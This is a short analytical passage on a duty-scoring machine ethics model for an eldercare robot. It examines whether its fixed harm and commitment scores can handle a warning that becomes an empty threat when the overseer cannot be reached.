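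The eldercare robot avoids the problem of "the other action". In the model that Liao and colleagues present, the decision tree scores each action from the situation, so removing one action from the list doesn't change the other scores. For example, charge, remind, engage and seek task all score −1 on harm after the patient refuses medication. If warn and notify were unavailable, all four would still score −1, and subtracting one action's harm score from another's would give 0.

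Fixed scores are wrong when an action's moral character depends on what else the robot can do. If the robot can't reach the overseer, its warning that it will notify them is an empty threat. None of the ten perceptions records whether the robot can carry out the threat, so if *notify* were removed from the published situation, *warn* would keep its scores and still rank first.

A designer could add a perception for whether the overseer is reachable, which would describe the action in more detail without listing all its alternatives. The tree could then score an empty threat as a violation of the duty to honour commitments. With a score of −1, warn would still beat seek task through clause 7, which allows warn to be one degree worse on commitments. With −2, the lowest possible score, the principle would give no verdict on the two actions.

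Changing the scores on that duty therefore can't make seek task preferable to an empty threat under the existing clauses. An ethicist would have to give GenEth a new case in which the robot can warn the patient but can't notify anyone.
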